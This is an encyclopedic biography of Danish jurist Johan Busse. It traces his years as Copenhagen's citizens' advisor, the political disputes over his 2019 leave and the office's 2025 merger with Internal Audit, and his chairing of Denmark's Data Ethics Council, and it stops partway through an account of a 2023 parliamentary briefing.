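# Johan Busse: Copenhagen citizens' advisor and chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council

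## Legal training and the citizens' advisor's office in Copenhagen

Johan Busse is a Danish jurist who spent about two decades as citizens' advisor (*borgerrådgiver*) in Copenhagen, the municipal ombudsman who takes complaints about how the city treats people. He also chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, an advisory body on the responsible use of data by companies and public authorities. His known posts, in order:

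- Before 2004: the Parliamentary Ombudsman, among other employers.
- From 2004 until at least June 2025: citizens' advisor in Copenhagen, with leave from October 2019 to sit as a temporary High Court judge.
- From 2019: chair of the Data Ethics Council.
- By April 2026: legal director at the Danish Institute for Human Rights.

### Education and early career

The sources consulted do not give the place or year of Busse's law degree, and they contain only one line about his working life before 2004. *Borgerrådgiverens Beretning 2004* (2005), the office's first annual report, credits him in its staffing section with experience from the Parliamentary Ombudsman "among others". The Parliamentary Ombudsman investigates complaints about public authorities on behalf of the Danish parliament. The sources do not record what Busse did there or for how long.

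In Denmark, a jurist is anyone with a law degree, and an attorney (*advokat*) is a jurist who also has a licence to practise. None of the sources consulted calls Busse an attorney.

Busse became Copenhagen's first citizens' advisor in 2004. The City Council (Borgerrepræsentationen) decided to create the office on 15 January, and he took up the post sometime between then and 23 August, when he gave a speech as citizens' advisor at the opening reception. In the foreword to *Borgerrådgiverens beretning 2018* (2019), which he signed that May, he wrote that the office's credibility still needed protecting after 15 years. A description of him as 15 years in the post therefore dates from about 2019.

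### Why Copenhagen wanted its own ombudsman

In October 2001, the City Council adopted two statements of intent with the 2002 budget that led to the office. The first was to consider whether the city could set up an independent complaints body, an "ombudsman", to make it easier to complain when services fell short of what politicians had promised. The second was for an independent complaints channel for ethnic minorities, with interpreters. Each went to a separate advisory committee. The integration committee then favoured a single body for everyone, with the expertise to handle discrimination complaints and the option of mediating, and the Council approved a plan along those lines in January 2004. In a description of its work from about 2021, the office, Borgerrådgiveren i Københavns Kommune, wrote that no other Danish municipality had anything like it.

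The advisor answered directly to the City Council, and only the Council could hire or dismiss him. The mayors who head the city's seven administrations could not instruct him. He chose his own staff, and the office had seven full-time posts at the start. A committee of Council members, Borgerrådgiverudvalget, followed his work. Mayors could not sit on it because he oversaw them. The committee could order him to look into an area of the administration, but neither it nor the Council had any say in his findings.

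This independence had weaknesses. At first it depended on a temporary exemption from the Ministry of the Interior and Health, which the Council had to reapply for every four years. The Finance Committee (Økonomiudvalget), which was also subject to the advisor's oversight, set the limits of the office's budget proposal. A majority of the Council could remove an advisor whose work it found unsatisfactory.

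### What the advisor could and could not do

People could complain to Busse about discrimination and about how the city had handled their case, how its staff had behaved, or how it carried out practical tasks such as home help or street cleaning. He assessed each complaint using the law, the unwritten principles of good administrative practice and the city's own policies. If he found a fault, he could criticise it or recommend that the administration address it.

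He could not overturn a decision or take up complaints about what it said, which were a matter for the appeal bodies. He also did not handle employment disputes or cases already before the courts, the municipal supervisory authority or the Parliamentary Ombudsman, and he normally did not take up matters more than a year old.

One early case in the first annual report shows how hard it can be to separate a decision from the handling behind it. A man with tax arrears complained that the tax administration had left out facts that supported writing off his debt. On its face, the complaint was about handling, because a Danish authority must establish the facts before it decides. But a breach of that duty can make the decision invalid, so a finding on the handling could have amounted to a finding on the decision. Busse declined the case. He cited a warning against such criticism in the papers behind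 the Council's 2004 decision, along with their advice to be cautious in choosing which complaints to investigate at all.

### One complaint from start to finish

A dispute over a parking fine, also from the first report, went through every stage. In September 2003 a woman was buying a parking ticket while a warden wrote out a fine for her car. According to the woman, the warden said she could not cancel the fine on the spot, but that the city would cancel it if the woman complained straight away. The woman complained the same day to Parkering København, the city's parking authority. A week later she received a letter promising an answer within three months, but the answer took five. In March 2004 Parkering København rejected her complaint because the warden did not remember the episode.

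The woman wrote to the citizens' advisor in July 2004, a month before the office opened. Busse asked Parkering København and the administration above it for their account. Parkering København admitted that it should have let her comment on the evidence before deciding, and reopened the case. It heard her and got a fuller statement from the warden, who said she would never promise a driver such a thing, and it upheld the fine in October.

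That left Busse with two incompatible versions of a conversation on the street. He said he could not tell which was right, but he could assess how the case was handled. He criticised the failure to hear the woman, citing section 19 of the Public Administration Act, as well as the total delay and the lack of any letter when the three months ran out. He also criticised Parkering København for waiting nearly five months to ask the warden what had happened, against its own practice of asking while memories were fresh, and for keeping no record of when her statements came in. The administration's management had by then apologised for the delay and for not hearing the woman.

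The woman got an apology, a second hearing and a finding in her favour on procedure, but she still had the fine. Other complainants got more. One woman could not get a clear answer from her local social centre about extra child benefit after her separation. Busse passed her complaint on without investigating it, and the centre apologised and paid the benefit retroactively.

### The first figures

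In its first seven months, to 31 March 2005, the office received 1,040 enquiries, of which 453 became written cases raising 667 separate points of complaint. It closed 537 of these points in the period and sent most of them, 317, to the administration concerned, because the city had decided that citizens and the administration should first try to settle complaints between themselves. It fully investigated only 38 points, from nine cases, and criticised the administration on 29 of them.

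The forwarded complaints are more informative than the investigated ones. Busse knew the outcome of 205 forwarded complaints, and in 121 (59%) the administration itself agreed with the citizen, wholly or in part. More than a third of all complaints were about slow or missing replies. About 70% of the closed points concerned the Family and Labour Market Administration, but by its own estimate it also received up to a million enquiries a year, so its share is less damning than it looks. Busse concluded in May 2005 that he had no basis for saying Copenhagen had special problems in general, though in some areas it did not always comply with the law or meet its own goals.

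As part of the plan, the committee had set a target of at least 20 mediations a year in discrimination cases. Only five of the points closed in the first seven months were about discrimination, and none led to mediation. A discrimination hotline followed in 2010, but by about 2021 it too was getting few calls. The committee kept it open partly to show that the office still cared about the subject.

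Based on its first months, the office projected about 750 written cases a year. Complaints fell to 746 in 2020, according to *Borgerrådgiverens beretning 2020* (2021). The two figures are probably not quite comparable, because by then an online form sent complaints straight to the administration if the citizen had not yet raised them there. Their similarity therefore does not show that demand stayed flat for sixteen years.

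### New powers, 2007 to 2012

Until the end of 2006, Busse could open an investigation only after somebody complained. After criticism of conditions in the city's nursing homes, the parties behind the 2007 budget agreed to let him open investigations on his own initiative, as the Parliamentary Ombudsman can. Borgerrådgiverudvalget (2006) took up the proposal that November in a paper Busse signed, and the Council approved it in December. This was probably the largest change to the office in his time, because people in nursing homes are among the least likely to file a complaint.

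In his report for 2009, Busse saw clear improvements in Copenhageners' legal protection (*retssikkerhed*), their assurance that authorities follow the law, give reasons and correct errors. But he said it was far too early to rest, because he still heard every day from people whose experiences the city could not be satisfied with. According to the trade news service DK Nyt, he wanted legal protection to get the same constant attention as the city's finances.

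The office got its own statute soon afterwards. The committee asked for one in August 2009, after a study trip to Montreal, and the Council adopted it on 11 March 2010, with effect from 1 April. Until then, the rules had been spread across several documents, and Busse had resolved unclear points by talking to the committee. The statute gave the administrations a deadline for answering him. His recommendations were still not binding, but the administrations now had to tell him if they did not intend to follow one. The statute also extended mediation beyond discrimination cases.

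In June 2012 the Council also gave the office a whistleblower scheme, which opened that autumn. City employees and business partners could report serious wrongdoing anonymously. The scheme was meant for cases where going through a manager or a union had failed or felt unsafe. One investigation, into the so-called Ringbo case, ended with the publication on 1 July 2016 of the advisor's report and an assessment by the law firm Norrbom Vinding of whether staff should face consequences. According to the web address of a news item linked in Københavns Kommune's memo on the publication, the result was criticism for errors in 2013 but no grounds for personnel cases.

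### Oversight through dialogue

The biggest change in method was Målrettet Indsats ("targeted effort"), which the office had fully phased in by 2015. The office aimed to find the citizen a solution as fast as possible and to keep formal oversight for cases where that failed.

The office now handled complaints in steps. Citizens who had not yet complained to the administration were directed there first. If they had already done so, or could not manage it alone, someone from the office phoned or e-mailed a contact person in the administration to ask what could be done, making clear that the aim was not to place blame. By about 2021 there were 52 such contacts across the seven administrations. If this did not resolve the complaint, the office wrote formally, perhaps to a more senior manager. The office requested the file and opened an investigation, which could end in criticism, only after these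 steps and only if the citizen's rights were still at stake or the city could learn something from the case. Complaints that raised a question of principle could skip the earlier steps.

The committee evaluated the method in 2016 and was pleased with it, as were citizens and staff. In its last years the office still settled the great majority of complaints informally, according to Borgerrådgiverudvalget's *Forslag til budget 2025*. But in another paper Borgerrådgiverudvalget noted that cases that were slow to resolve strained the office's resources and lengthened its handling times. The method also carries a risk, because a fault corrected over the phone leaves less of a trace than one set out in a report. The office tried to reduce this risk by recording informal contacts in its statistics.

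Formal investigations could still change how the city was organised. The Children and Youth Committee decided to set up a central unit for written complaints about schools and day care, and another to mediate conflicts, after separate inquiries by the office and by Internal Audit, the city's financial control unit.

As part of the same approach, the office taught about 500 city employees a year in courses that were free to the administrations. Any employee could also call its jurists for advice on administrative law until eight in the evening, and the office published *KlarRet*, a short guide for caseworkers. The sources consulted attribute this teaching to the office and mention no teaching post or minor public appointments held by Busse himself. It is hard to say how much of the office's work he did personally. In his 2019 application for leave, Busse wrote that his colleague Anne-Sophie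 Hermansen, who had been there since the office opened, had shared the daily management with him for about ten years.

### Imitators and evaluators

In 2005 the committee had adopted a vision of Copenhagen's office as a model for other municipalities. Others did follow, and by about 2021 more than 40 municipalities had a citizens' advisor, according to the office's description of its work. The legal think tank Justitia contributed to this trend. *Borgerrådgivere* (Eiriksson and Nordland 2020) presented such offices as a safeguard of citizens' legal protection, and parliament afterwards set aside money for more municipalities to create them.

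In February 2019 the City Council commissioned the law firm Horten to evaluate the office. Horten found great satisfaction with having a strong and well-funded advisor, and thought the work that directly involved citizens went very well. It was less satisfied with relations inside the city hall, where the administrations made too little use of the office for advice and training. Horten did not think that would change unless the two sides cooperated better. It wanted the office to show more understanding that it was part of the municipality despite its independence, and said the administrations' top managers had to back the office. This account comes from the office's own summary, which quotes the criticism at length.

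A 2019 survey of city employees partly supports Horten. Three in four had heard of the citizens' advisor, but only a third referred citizens there when relevant, and 28% knew that the office carried out oversight in individual cases and on its own initiative. The Council responded to the evaluation by updating the statute but left the advisor's powers unchanged.

On 18 April 2026 Retspolitisk Forening, an association concerned with legal policy, gave Busse its honorary prize for his work as citizens' advisor, a post the city had by then merged into a larger control unit. In his speech, as reported by Olsen (2026) in *Johan Busse har modtaget Retspolitisk Forenings ærespris, KAFKAT*, he said that everybody makes mistakes and that advisors can usually sort them out with little trouble, together with the many good people in the municipalities. But he said advisors also tend to have been disowned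 and told that children should be quiet when the grown-ups are talking.

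## The disputes of 2019 and 2025 over the citizens' advisor

In 2019 the City Council voted to give Busse leave to sit as a temporary judge, without promising him his post as citizens' advisor back. In 2025 it voted to abolish the post.

### The High Court appointment

By the end of April 2019, Dommerudnævnelsesrådet, the council that recommends judges to the Danish minister of justice, had chosen Busse as a temporary High Court judge (*konstitueret landsdommer*). He was to sit at the Eastern High Court for nine months from 1 October. Deputy judges normally finish their training with such an appointment, but the council also uses these appointments to recruit jurists from elsewhere. According to the council's *Årsberetning 2019*, 11 of its 27 recommendations for these training posts that year went to deputy judges and six to people from the police and prosecution service. Busse was the only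 citizens' advisor on the list. The minister followed every recommendation.

Busse could not be judge and advisor at the same time, and his appointment as judge would end in late June 2020. He therefore asked the chair of the Borgerrådgiverudvalget committee for unpaid leave in *Ansøgning om orlov* (Busse, 2019), and wrote that he did not intend to give up his permanent job as advisor. He suggested Anne-Sophie Hermansen as his stand-in, a role she was willing to take, though she did not want the post permanently.

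The office's statute had a procedure for hiring and dismissing the advisor. Busse assumed that it also applied to leave, and the city's personnel lawyers agreed. The procedure required a statement from the Citizens' Advisor Committee (Borgerrådgiverudvalget), a recommendation from the Finance Committee and a decision by the City Council. Mørch (2019) requested the statement on 10 May on behalf of the Finance Administration (Økonomiforvaltningen), in *Anmodning om erklæring fra Borgerrådgiverudvalget i forbindelse med ønske om orlov*. The Citizens' Advisor Committee supported the leave and said it fully trusted Busse's choice of stand-in.

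### A "good" post, but not necessarily his own

The Finance Administration, one of the seven administrations that Busse oversaw, wrote the proposal for the politicians. Københavns Kommune (2019) lifted the confidentiality of the papers the day after the Council's vote. Under the proposal, Busse would get his leave and could return to a "good" post in the municipality on a head of office's pay. He would have to say within six months whether he wanted to do so. Hermansen would act as advisor for up to nine months.

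The guaranteed pay was probably lower than the advisor's pay. The advisor was in the city's pay band 3 and an ordinary head of office in band 2, and the administration thought it would be unusual to guarantee more than the new job paid.

The administration argued mainly that the needs of the office should count for more than the person who held it. Horten's evaluation of the office was under way and would finish during the leave, and the administration did not want the Council to commit itself before seeing the result. It also noted that Busse was not entitled to a leave of absence, that he might not come back, and that the city was generally reluctant to give managers leave. In favour of his request, it mentioned continuity and the qualified stand-in he had already found. The proposal contained no criticism of his work.

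Busse had used the same evaluation to argue the opposite. He thought Hermansen would cause the least disruption and could carry out the Council's decisions on the evaluation without delay. In the annual report he signed that May, Borgerrådgiveren i Københavns Kommune, he said he looked forward to seeing what improvements the Council wanted.

The administration's case was weaker than it looks, because even with a guarantee that returned Busse to the post, the Council could have changed the statute, the budget or the advisor's tasks. The guarantee would only have made it harder to replace him. The administration itself told the politicians that they could lawfully promise him the post, with the same six-month deadline, so the choice was political.

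In the Finance Committee on 11 June, the Red–Green Alliance and the Conservatives proposed an amendment to grant Busse leave with a guarantee that he could return as citizens' advisor. The committee split 5–5, with one abstention, so the amendment failed.

### Djøf's objections and the city's reply

On 19 June, the day before the Council was to decide, Busse's union wrote to the members of both committees. The union, Djøf, represents jurists, economists and other graduates. The city's personnel lawyers answered its two objections the next day in Københavns Kommune's *Svar på DJØF's henvendelse vedr. behandling af Borgerrådgiver Johan Busses anmodning* (2019), which is also the source for Djøf's arguments.

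Busse was a *tjenestemand*, a public servant employed under special regulations that give stronger protection than an ordinary contract. Djøf argued that the terms of the leave broke these regulations because they amounted to a demotion or a transfer. The lawyers replied that section 39 of the regulations gives a right to take leave only in certain situations, which do not include a training appointment as a judge. Busse's request came under section 38, which leaves the decision to the municipality. Under the official commentary on that section, a municipality that grants leave should clearly describe the terms of a return, such as what kind of post it can offer. The lawyers took this to mean that the municipality could offer a different post, and KL, the association of Danish municipalities, agreed with them. On the text they quoted, this answer is fairly strong, because Busse had no right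 to the leave and the city could attach conditions to it.

Djøf also argued that the city should have heard Busse before the politicians dealt with his request. Busse had criticised Parkering København for neglecting the same duty in the parking case from his first year. The duty applies when an authority makes a "decision" (*afgørelse*) under the Public Administration Act, meaning that it unilaterally determines someone's legal position. The lawyers said the Council was only considering, as an employer, whether to make an agreement about leave.

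The lawyers' position was less certain on this point. Djøf had cited the state's own personnel guidance, which lists the granting of leave as an example of a decision, and Københavns Kommune conceded that this was the practice in central government. The lawyers found no municipal practice or court ruling, so they relied on a 2001 statement by the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who had treated a refusal of educational leave under an earlier leave act as a matter of contract. Their fallback argument, which was better, was that the case contained no facts Busse did not already know, so the city had nothing to hear him about.

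### The tie of 20 June 2019

Busse and Hermansen asked the Council to take the case in open session, and it did. The Red–Green Alliance and the Conservatives put their amendment forward again, but it failed on a 26–26 tie. The Council then approved the administration's proposal without a vote.

| | Finance Committee, 11 June | City Council, 20 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For guaranteeing his post | 5: Red–Green Alliance, Social Liberals, Conservatives | 26: the same parties, the Alternative, Liberal Alliance and one member of the Danish People's Party |
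| Against | 5: Social Democrats, Liberals (Venstre), Danish People's Party | 26: Social Democrats, Socialist People's Party, Liberals (Venstre) and one member of the Danish People's Party |
| Abstained | 1: the Alternative | None |

The guarantee that would have secured Busse his post fell one vote short. The Social Democrats and Venstre, traditionally the two largest rivals in Danish politics, voted together against it, while the parties furthest to their left and right voted for it.

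Busse nevertheless returned to the post. Hermansen signed the annual report for 2019, Borgerrådgiveren (2020), as acting advisor in May 2020. A year later, Busse signed the next report from Borgerrådgiveren i Københavns Kommune as citizens' advisor. The sources consulted do not show when he returned or who decided it. The case papers are attached to a later agenda, but the sources do not include the decision taken at that meeting.

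In 2020, after Horten completed the evaluation that the administration had wanted to wait for, the Council added a rule to the statute that the advisor must have a law degree, as Busse does. The rule came up again in 2025.

### The agreement to merge, May 2025

On 7 May 2025, parties on the City Council agreed on a new division of tasks among the city's administrations. As part of the deal, they wanted to merge the citizens' advisor's office with Internal Audit, and to merge the two committees that followed them.

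Borgerrådgiveren's *Bemærkninger til udkast til funktionsbeskrivelse for Den Uafhængige Kontrol- og Rådgivningsfunktion* (2025) quotes the parties' reasons for the merger. They wrote that Copenhagen was a large and increasingly complex organisation and that this, together with fast digital development, placed greater demands on those who oversee the city. Both units already oversaw the city, and the parties expected a merger to strengthen control and let the two professions draw on each other. The new unit would stay independent and answer directly to the City Council.

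Busse received the draft rules for the new unit on 15 May, with a deadline of 21 May. He asked the Finance Administration for any background notes explaining the merger, so that he could assess the draft against them. The administration told him to assess it against the political agreement and the existing rules. Busse concluded that there were no such notes.

In his signed comments, Busse did not oppose the merger itself, but asked how the draft would achieve the strengthening the parties said they wanted. He wrote that it mostly combined the two existing sets of rules. In his view, it gave the unit neither better access to information nor a stronger response when an administration repeatedly or seriously failed to respect citizens' rights, ignored the advisor's recommendations, or handed over material late or not at all.

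Busse had recent examples of administrations not following his office's recommendations. On the day the draft arrived, his office told the citizens' advisor committee (Borgerrådgiverudvalget) that the Children and Youth Administration was not following its recommendations on children who refuse to go to school. The statute allowed the office only to inform the politicians. In another case, described in the office's 2025 handouts, the Parliamentary Ombudsman had criticised the city for withholding a man's benefits for a year because he had not named a bank account, although naming one is voluntary. The employment administration kept telling people that they had to name one, and Busse's office recommended a change in October 2024. The administration had not acted by December, and said it had corrected its practice only after a meeting in January 2025.

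Busse's second point was about who could lead the unit. The head would have the title of citizens' advisor, head of audit and data protection officer. The draft no longer required a law degree, only "a relevant professional education" and suitable skills and experience. Busse did not object to this directly, but remarked that the requirement added little to what applies to any public manager, and cited the Ministry of Justice's advice that laws should not contain superfluous material. He asked the administration to pass his comments to the politicians unedited and in full. The wording he had criticised remained in the rules the Council adopted.

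### The council for vulnerable people

On 18 June, the day before the vote, the city's advisory council for vulnerable people, Københavns Kommunes Udsatteråd, made a much broader protest. In *Vedrørende beslutningen om at nedlægge den selvstændige borgerrådgiverfunktion* (2025), it asked the City Council to reconsider. Its chair, Maja Løvbjerg Hansen, wrote that nobody had consulted the Udsatteråd or other relevant councils, and that the capital was in effect winding up its citizens' advisor.

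The letter's legal argument rested on section 65 e of the Local Government Act. As the council summarised it, the section requires a citizens' advisor to be independent of the daily administration and answer directly to the elected council, outside the control of mayors and standing committees. It also limits the advisor to advising and guiding citizens and overseeing the administration. The council feared that a transfer to Internal Audit would undermine this independence, because it saw Internal Audit as a tool of management.

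The parties had agreed on something slightly different, a new unit that would also answer directly to the City Council and so, on paper, be as independent of the mayors as the old office. The council had a stronger argument about timing. It pointed out that vulnerable Copenhageners already faced reforms of cash benefits, employment services and help for homeless people, as well as a reorganisation of the Social Services Administration. Since that reorganisation in January, Borgerrådgiveren had heard from markedly more people than usual who could not reach anyone in the administration or find out who their caseworker was. They would be the people most in need of an advisor while the office was being rebuilt.

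### The vote of 19 June 2025 and the question it left open

On 19 June 2025, the City Council voted to merge the two units into the Independent Control and Advisory Function. It replaced the posts of citizens' advisor and head of audit with a single new post, head of the whole unit.

Borgerrådgiveren (2025) quotes a note that some parties added to the minutes. The parties wanted two teams, one for citizens' advice and one for audit, each led and staffed by people with the right legal or auditing skills. Citing section 65 e, they also wanted employees in the advisor's team to do only that team's work.

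The note answers much of the legal objection as it applies to the staff. It does not settle whether one person can be citizens' advisor and also head an audit department if the law limits an advisor to guidance and oversight. Auditing is arguably a form of oversight of the administration. The sources consulted contain no ruling on this question.

### Preparing a merger without a plan

The Finance Administration asked the two units to prepare the merger themselves. By 15 August, Borgerrådgiveren had many unanswered questions, including who would recruit the two team leaders, what they would be responsible for and how the city would pay for them. The parties had left such questions to a new joint committee. But as Busse's office understood it, the Council would not appoint that committee until after New Year, when the merger would already be in force.

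The city's other administrations had to fill in templates setting out the goals, success criteria, expected gains and risks of their parts of the May agreement, but the Finance Administration exempted the two control units. Busse's office thought it could not say anything meaningful about goals anyway, since it had seen only the text of the agreement. As a result, the merger has no published success criteria, so it will be hard to judge later whether it worked.

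The office was most worried about its staff, who had more than 100 years of combined experience with its cases and with whistleblowing. Training a new jurist took at least a year. The employees said jointly that they were unsure whether they could see themselves working in the new unit. The office had reason to stress the problems because it was losing its chief, but the gap in the timetable and the missing goals were matters of fact.

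### Auditors, advisors and what changed

Busse argued his case publicly in an essay in the newspaper Politiken on 4 November 2025. In the passages Olsen quotes, he called Internal Audit wholly necessary but very difficult to combine with his own function. He wrote that auditors see the world mostly in numbers, rounding and economic effects, while citizens' advisors see it mostly in language, details and human consequences. He also wrote that some advisors in Danish municipalities faced systematic opposition when they did their job, and that too few people talked about how this harmed them.

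Olsen also quotes Busse as saying that the Council had replaced the office with a weakened version without any analysis, without involving citizens, staff, councils or civil society, and with nobody willing to explain or defend the decision. The administration failed to produce any background notes in May, which fits the first charge. The council for vulnerable people also complained about the lack of consultation, though Busse's own office had six days to comment. The last charge goes too far if he meant that the parties gave no reasons, because the May agreement gave some. These were general aims, however, and the agreement did not explain why a merger was the way to achieve them.

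The new unit, which also includes the data protection officer and the whistleblower unit, opened on 1 January 2026. Its head responded to the critics in the foreword to Københavns Kommune's *Borgerrådgiverens Beretning 2025* (2026), writing that Copenhagen still had a citizens' advisor, with the same tasks as before the merger.

This contradicts Busse's essay less than it seems to, because the head was writing about the list of tasks, while Busse was writing about who would do them and how they would look at a case. The merger mainly changed the top of the organisation. Legal expertise became a requirement for a team leader and was no longer required of the citizens' advisor. The 2025 report describes no progress on the powers Busse had asked for, and the advisor's recommendations are still not binding.

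The figures in the same report cannot be used to settle the matter, because they cover the last year of the old office. In 2025 the office settled 1,111 cases through dialogue or mediation and completed only 12 formal investigations, six of them on its own initiative. Complaints rose by 9.4%, after a rise of 7.3% the year before. If the new unit does fewer or weaker investigations, the effect will be hard to see in the totals, because investigations already made up only about 1% of cases.

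### The Institute for Human Rights and the KAFKAT prize

The Council's decision ended Busse's time as citizens' advisor. By 18 April 2026 he was legal director (*juridisk chef*) at the Danish Institute for Human Rights, the country's national human rights institution. The sources consulted do not show his last working day as advisor, whether he applied to lead the new unit, or his start date and duties at the institute.

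Olsen mentions the title in her report on the KAFKAT, the honorary prize that Retspolitisk Forening gave Busse that day. She sits on the association's board and sides with him on the merger in her article. The prize is a statuette of a winged cat woman, inspired by Franz Kafka, whose novel *The Trial* is about a man who is prosecuted without ever learning the charge. Busse said he was glad to join the earlier winners and mentioned Preben Wilhjelm, the first recipient.

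Another board member, Julie Jeeg, explained the choice. She compared being without a citizens' advisor to shouting under water, and described the case of a parent on leave with an acutely ill child. Frederiksberg and then Copenhagen refused the parent financial help, and the parent had to complain twice to the national appeals board. The authorities had mistaken an adjustment from an earlier year for current income, which made the parent seem ineligible. According to Jeeg, even the head of the department could not see the error, which the parent had found in a few minutes. The case is a good example of why people need help against an authority, but a weaker one of Busse's distinction between the two professions, since an auditor might well have spotted the error too.

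## Appointment as chair of the Data Ethics Council

Busse became chair of Denmark's new Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd) while he was citizens' advisor. He was chair by 3 April 2019, stayed on after leaving the advisor job, and still held the post in September 2026.

### Where the council came from

On 12 March 2018 the Danish government appointed an expert group on data ethics. Data ethics concerns whether a use of data is defensible, even when it is legal. The Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs asked the group to consider whether Danish companies could gain a competitive advantage by using data responsibly (*The Danish Government appoints new expert group on data ethics*, 2018).

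The Danish Expert Group on Data Ethics published its report, *Data for the Benefit of the People*, in November 2018. The first of its nine recommendations was to create an independent council. The council's members would promote data ethics in the business community, maintain an oath for people who work with data and a toolbox for companies, and help develop a seal for products that met data ethics requirements. The group had worked only on business, but thought somebody also had to deal with the public sector.

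According to DANSK IT's *Dataetik*, a set of recommendations from the association for IT professionals, the government decided in autumn 2018 to create a data ethics council as part of a reform called "World-class digital service". The expert group's draft, which the Danish Disruption Council discussed on 13 September, may have prompted the decision. The group's final report probably did not, because DANSK IT was still expecting the group's recommendations when it wrote *Dataetik*.

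### The terms of reference

The council's terms of reference, Finansministeriet's *Kommissorium for Dataetisk Råd* (2019), date from 30 January 2019 and cover companies and public authorities. They define data ethics as the ethical side of the relationship between technology and citizens' fundamental rights and legal protection, and society's basic values. The definition is not limited to personal data, and the examples include bias in the data used to train machine learning systems, products designed to be addictive, and robots in customer service.

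The council's job is to advise parliament, ministers and public authorities, publish recommendations, encourage public debate and report to the government once a year. It also acts as a sounding board for authorities working on data ethics. It can choose its own subjects, and the government can ask it to look at others.

The council works within strict limits. It may not discuss legal problems in legislation, take a position on individual cases or judge whether anyone has followed the law. It may not comment on good data processing practice in response to a case pending before Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection agency, though it may discuss a technology involved in a case in general terms. It also does not handle health research projects, which go to the research ethics committees. This was almost the reverse of Busse's work in Copenhagen, where he dealt with individual complaints and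 assessed them mainly against the law.

The terms favour data use. They open with the public debate and the dilemmas that technology raises for privacy, transparency and legal protection, but then stress how much society gains from data and require the council to respect society's need for it. Ministers had to choose members mainly for their practical or technical knowledge of technology in business or public administration, so that the council could offer decision-makers concrete help.

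The council's terms contain almost nothing about resources and specify no budget, number of staff or fee for members. The council is independent of the government, but the Justice Ministry, the Agency for Digitisation under the Finance Ministry and the Business Authority under the Business Ministry jointly provided its first secretariat. It therefore depended for its staff on ministries whose projects it might want to criticise, whereas Busse hired his own staff as citizens' advisor.

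### The first members

The council began with 12 seats. Members serve for four years, and ministers can extend this once. The Justice Ministry's list of 3 April 2019, Justitsministeriet's *Medlemmer af Dataetisk Råd* (2019), shows who chose whom:

| Who appointed them | Members |
| --- | --- |
| Justice minister, in consultation with the business and innovation ministers | Johan Busse, citizens' advisor in Copenhagen (chair) |
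| Justice minister | Jonas Christoffersen, director of the Danish Institute for Human Rights; Mikkel Flyverbom, professor at Copenhagen Business School; Janne Rothmar Herrmann, professor at the University of Copenhagen |
| Business minister | Christiane Vejlø, head of Electronista Media and radio host; Mikkel Holm Sørensen, head of the company Kl. 7; Jesper Bæk Overgaard, data and analytics manager at the telecoms company TDC |
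| Innovation minister | Rikke Hvilshøj, head of DANSK IT; Camilla Gregersen, chair of the union Dansk Magisterforening; Thomas Senderovitz, head of the Danish Medicines Agency |
| Justice minister, on the nomination of parliament's Legal Affairs Committee | Two seats, both still empty |

The business minister picked three people from companies, while the justice minister picked two academics and the head of the institute where Busse later became legal director. Busse was the only one on the list who worked for a municipality.

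Neither the list nor the other sources consulted give an official reason for choosing him. The terms set no special requirements for the chair, but they include legal protection in their definition of data ethics. Busse had worked on legal protection in Copenhagen for about 15 years, so the ministers may have considered him an obvious candidate, but this is a guess.

That October, Busse began nine months as a temporary High Court judge, and the sources do not show whether he stepped back from the council during that time.

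### One council advises, the other decides

Denmark also has a Data Protection Council (Datarådet), which is easy to confuse with Busse's Data Ethics Council. It is part of Datatilsynet, the data protection agency, and decides cases under data protection law. Under its rules of procedure, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om forretningsorden for Datarådet*, it takes cases that raise questions of principle, are of considerable general interest or have major consequences for an authority or company. It can also take a case for other special reasons or at a member's request. The agency's secretariat decides the rest.

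A High Court or Supreme Court judge chairs the Data Protection Council. It decides by simple majority, and the chair's vote settles a tie. According to Datatilsynet's *The Danish Data Protection Council*, members can lose their seats during a term only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the requirements of the job. The Data Ethics Council's terms have no rules on voting and no similar protection against removal.

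Authorities and companies can ignore Busse's council, a weakness that worried DANSK IT before the council existed. DANSK IT supported the idea of a council and wanted members from many backgrounds, so that it could handle technical, ethical and legal dilemmas. But DANSK IT insisted that the council's recommendations must lead to action elsewhere in the system. It also wanted more money for Datatilsynet and a stronger mandate for the Data Protection Council.

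Under the stronger mandate DANSK IT wanted, the Data Protection Council would have used what it learned from deciding individual cases to recommend changes to the law, but it would not have gained more power to ban things. The government instead gave the advisory role to a new council and kept that council out of both individual cases and legal questions.

But a body that enforces data protection law can stop only what the law forbids, and the Data Ethics Council exists largely to consider uses that are lawful but still raise serious questions about rights or values. If the council, which is appointed, could ban those uses, it would be overruling parliament. The council can also discuss a technology before anyone has a case to bring.

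This is a convincing defence of giving advice, but it assumes that the government asks for the advice and answers it. Often it has not asked:

- In October 2023, Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen, a member of parliament for the Socialist People's Party, asked a minister to confirm that the council had not been consulted on a bill. Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet (2023) answered that the council had not so far been on the responsible agency's consultation list.
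- In June 2025 the council assessed a bill on the intelligence service PET, because the government had introduced it without a data ethics assessment. It sent the result, Dataetisk Råd's *Dataetisk konsekvensvurdering af lovforslag om Politiets Efterretningstjeneste (PET)* (2025), to parliament's digitalisation committee.
- In December 2025 the council was missing from the consultation list for a draft law on AI in care for older people, a subject squarely within its remit. It replied anyway, in Dataetisk Råd's *høringssvar til høring over udkast til lov om ændring af ældreloven* (2025).

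There is some evidence of the council's influence. In February 2025 parliament's digitalisation committee (Folketingets Udvalg for Digitalisering og It) asked the digital minister, Caroline Stage, to respond to the council's report on generative AI in public authorities (*DIU Alm.del*, 2025). Stage (2025) replied in *DIU Alm.del* that she agreed in principle that authorities should start with low-risk uses, and that the government's AI taskforce would take the recommendations into account. But she noted that several of them fitted the approach of the EU's AI regulation, so her letter is better evidence of agreement than of influence.

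In Copenhagen, the city's administrations had to tell Busse if they did not intend to follow one of his recommendations, which partly solved the same problem. The Data Ethics Council's terms do not require ministers to do this, or to consult the council at all. Adding both requirements would address much of the objection without turning the council into a regulator.

### The briefing of February 2023

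On 1 February 2023 Busse introduced the council to parliament's digitalisation committee. His slides, *En kort indkøring til Dataetisk Råd* (Busse, 2023), started by describing data ethics more plainly than the official account does, as something that applies in the real world and secures real people's rights and their trust in authorities, companies and each other. He said new technology brought both opportunities and dilemmas, and that the council was there to support its ethically sustainable use. His example of considering data ethics from the start was Smitte|stop, Denmark's covid-19 contact-tracing app.

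He divided the work, as the terms do, into public debate and support for responsible use of data by companies and authorities. The support track still included the expert group's idea of data ethics as a competitive advantage.

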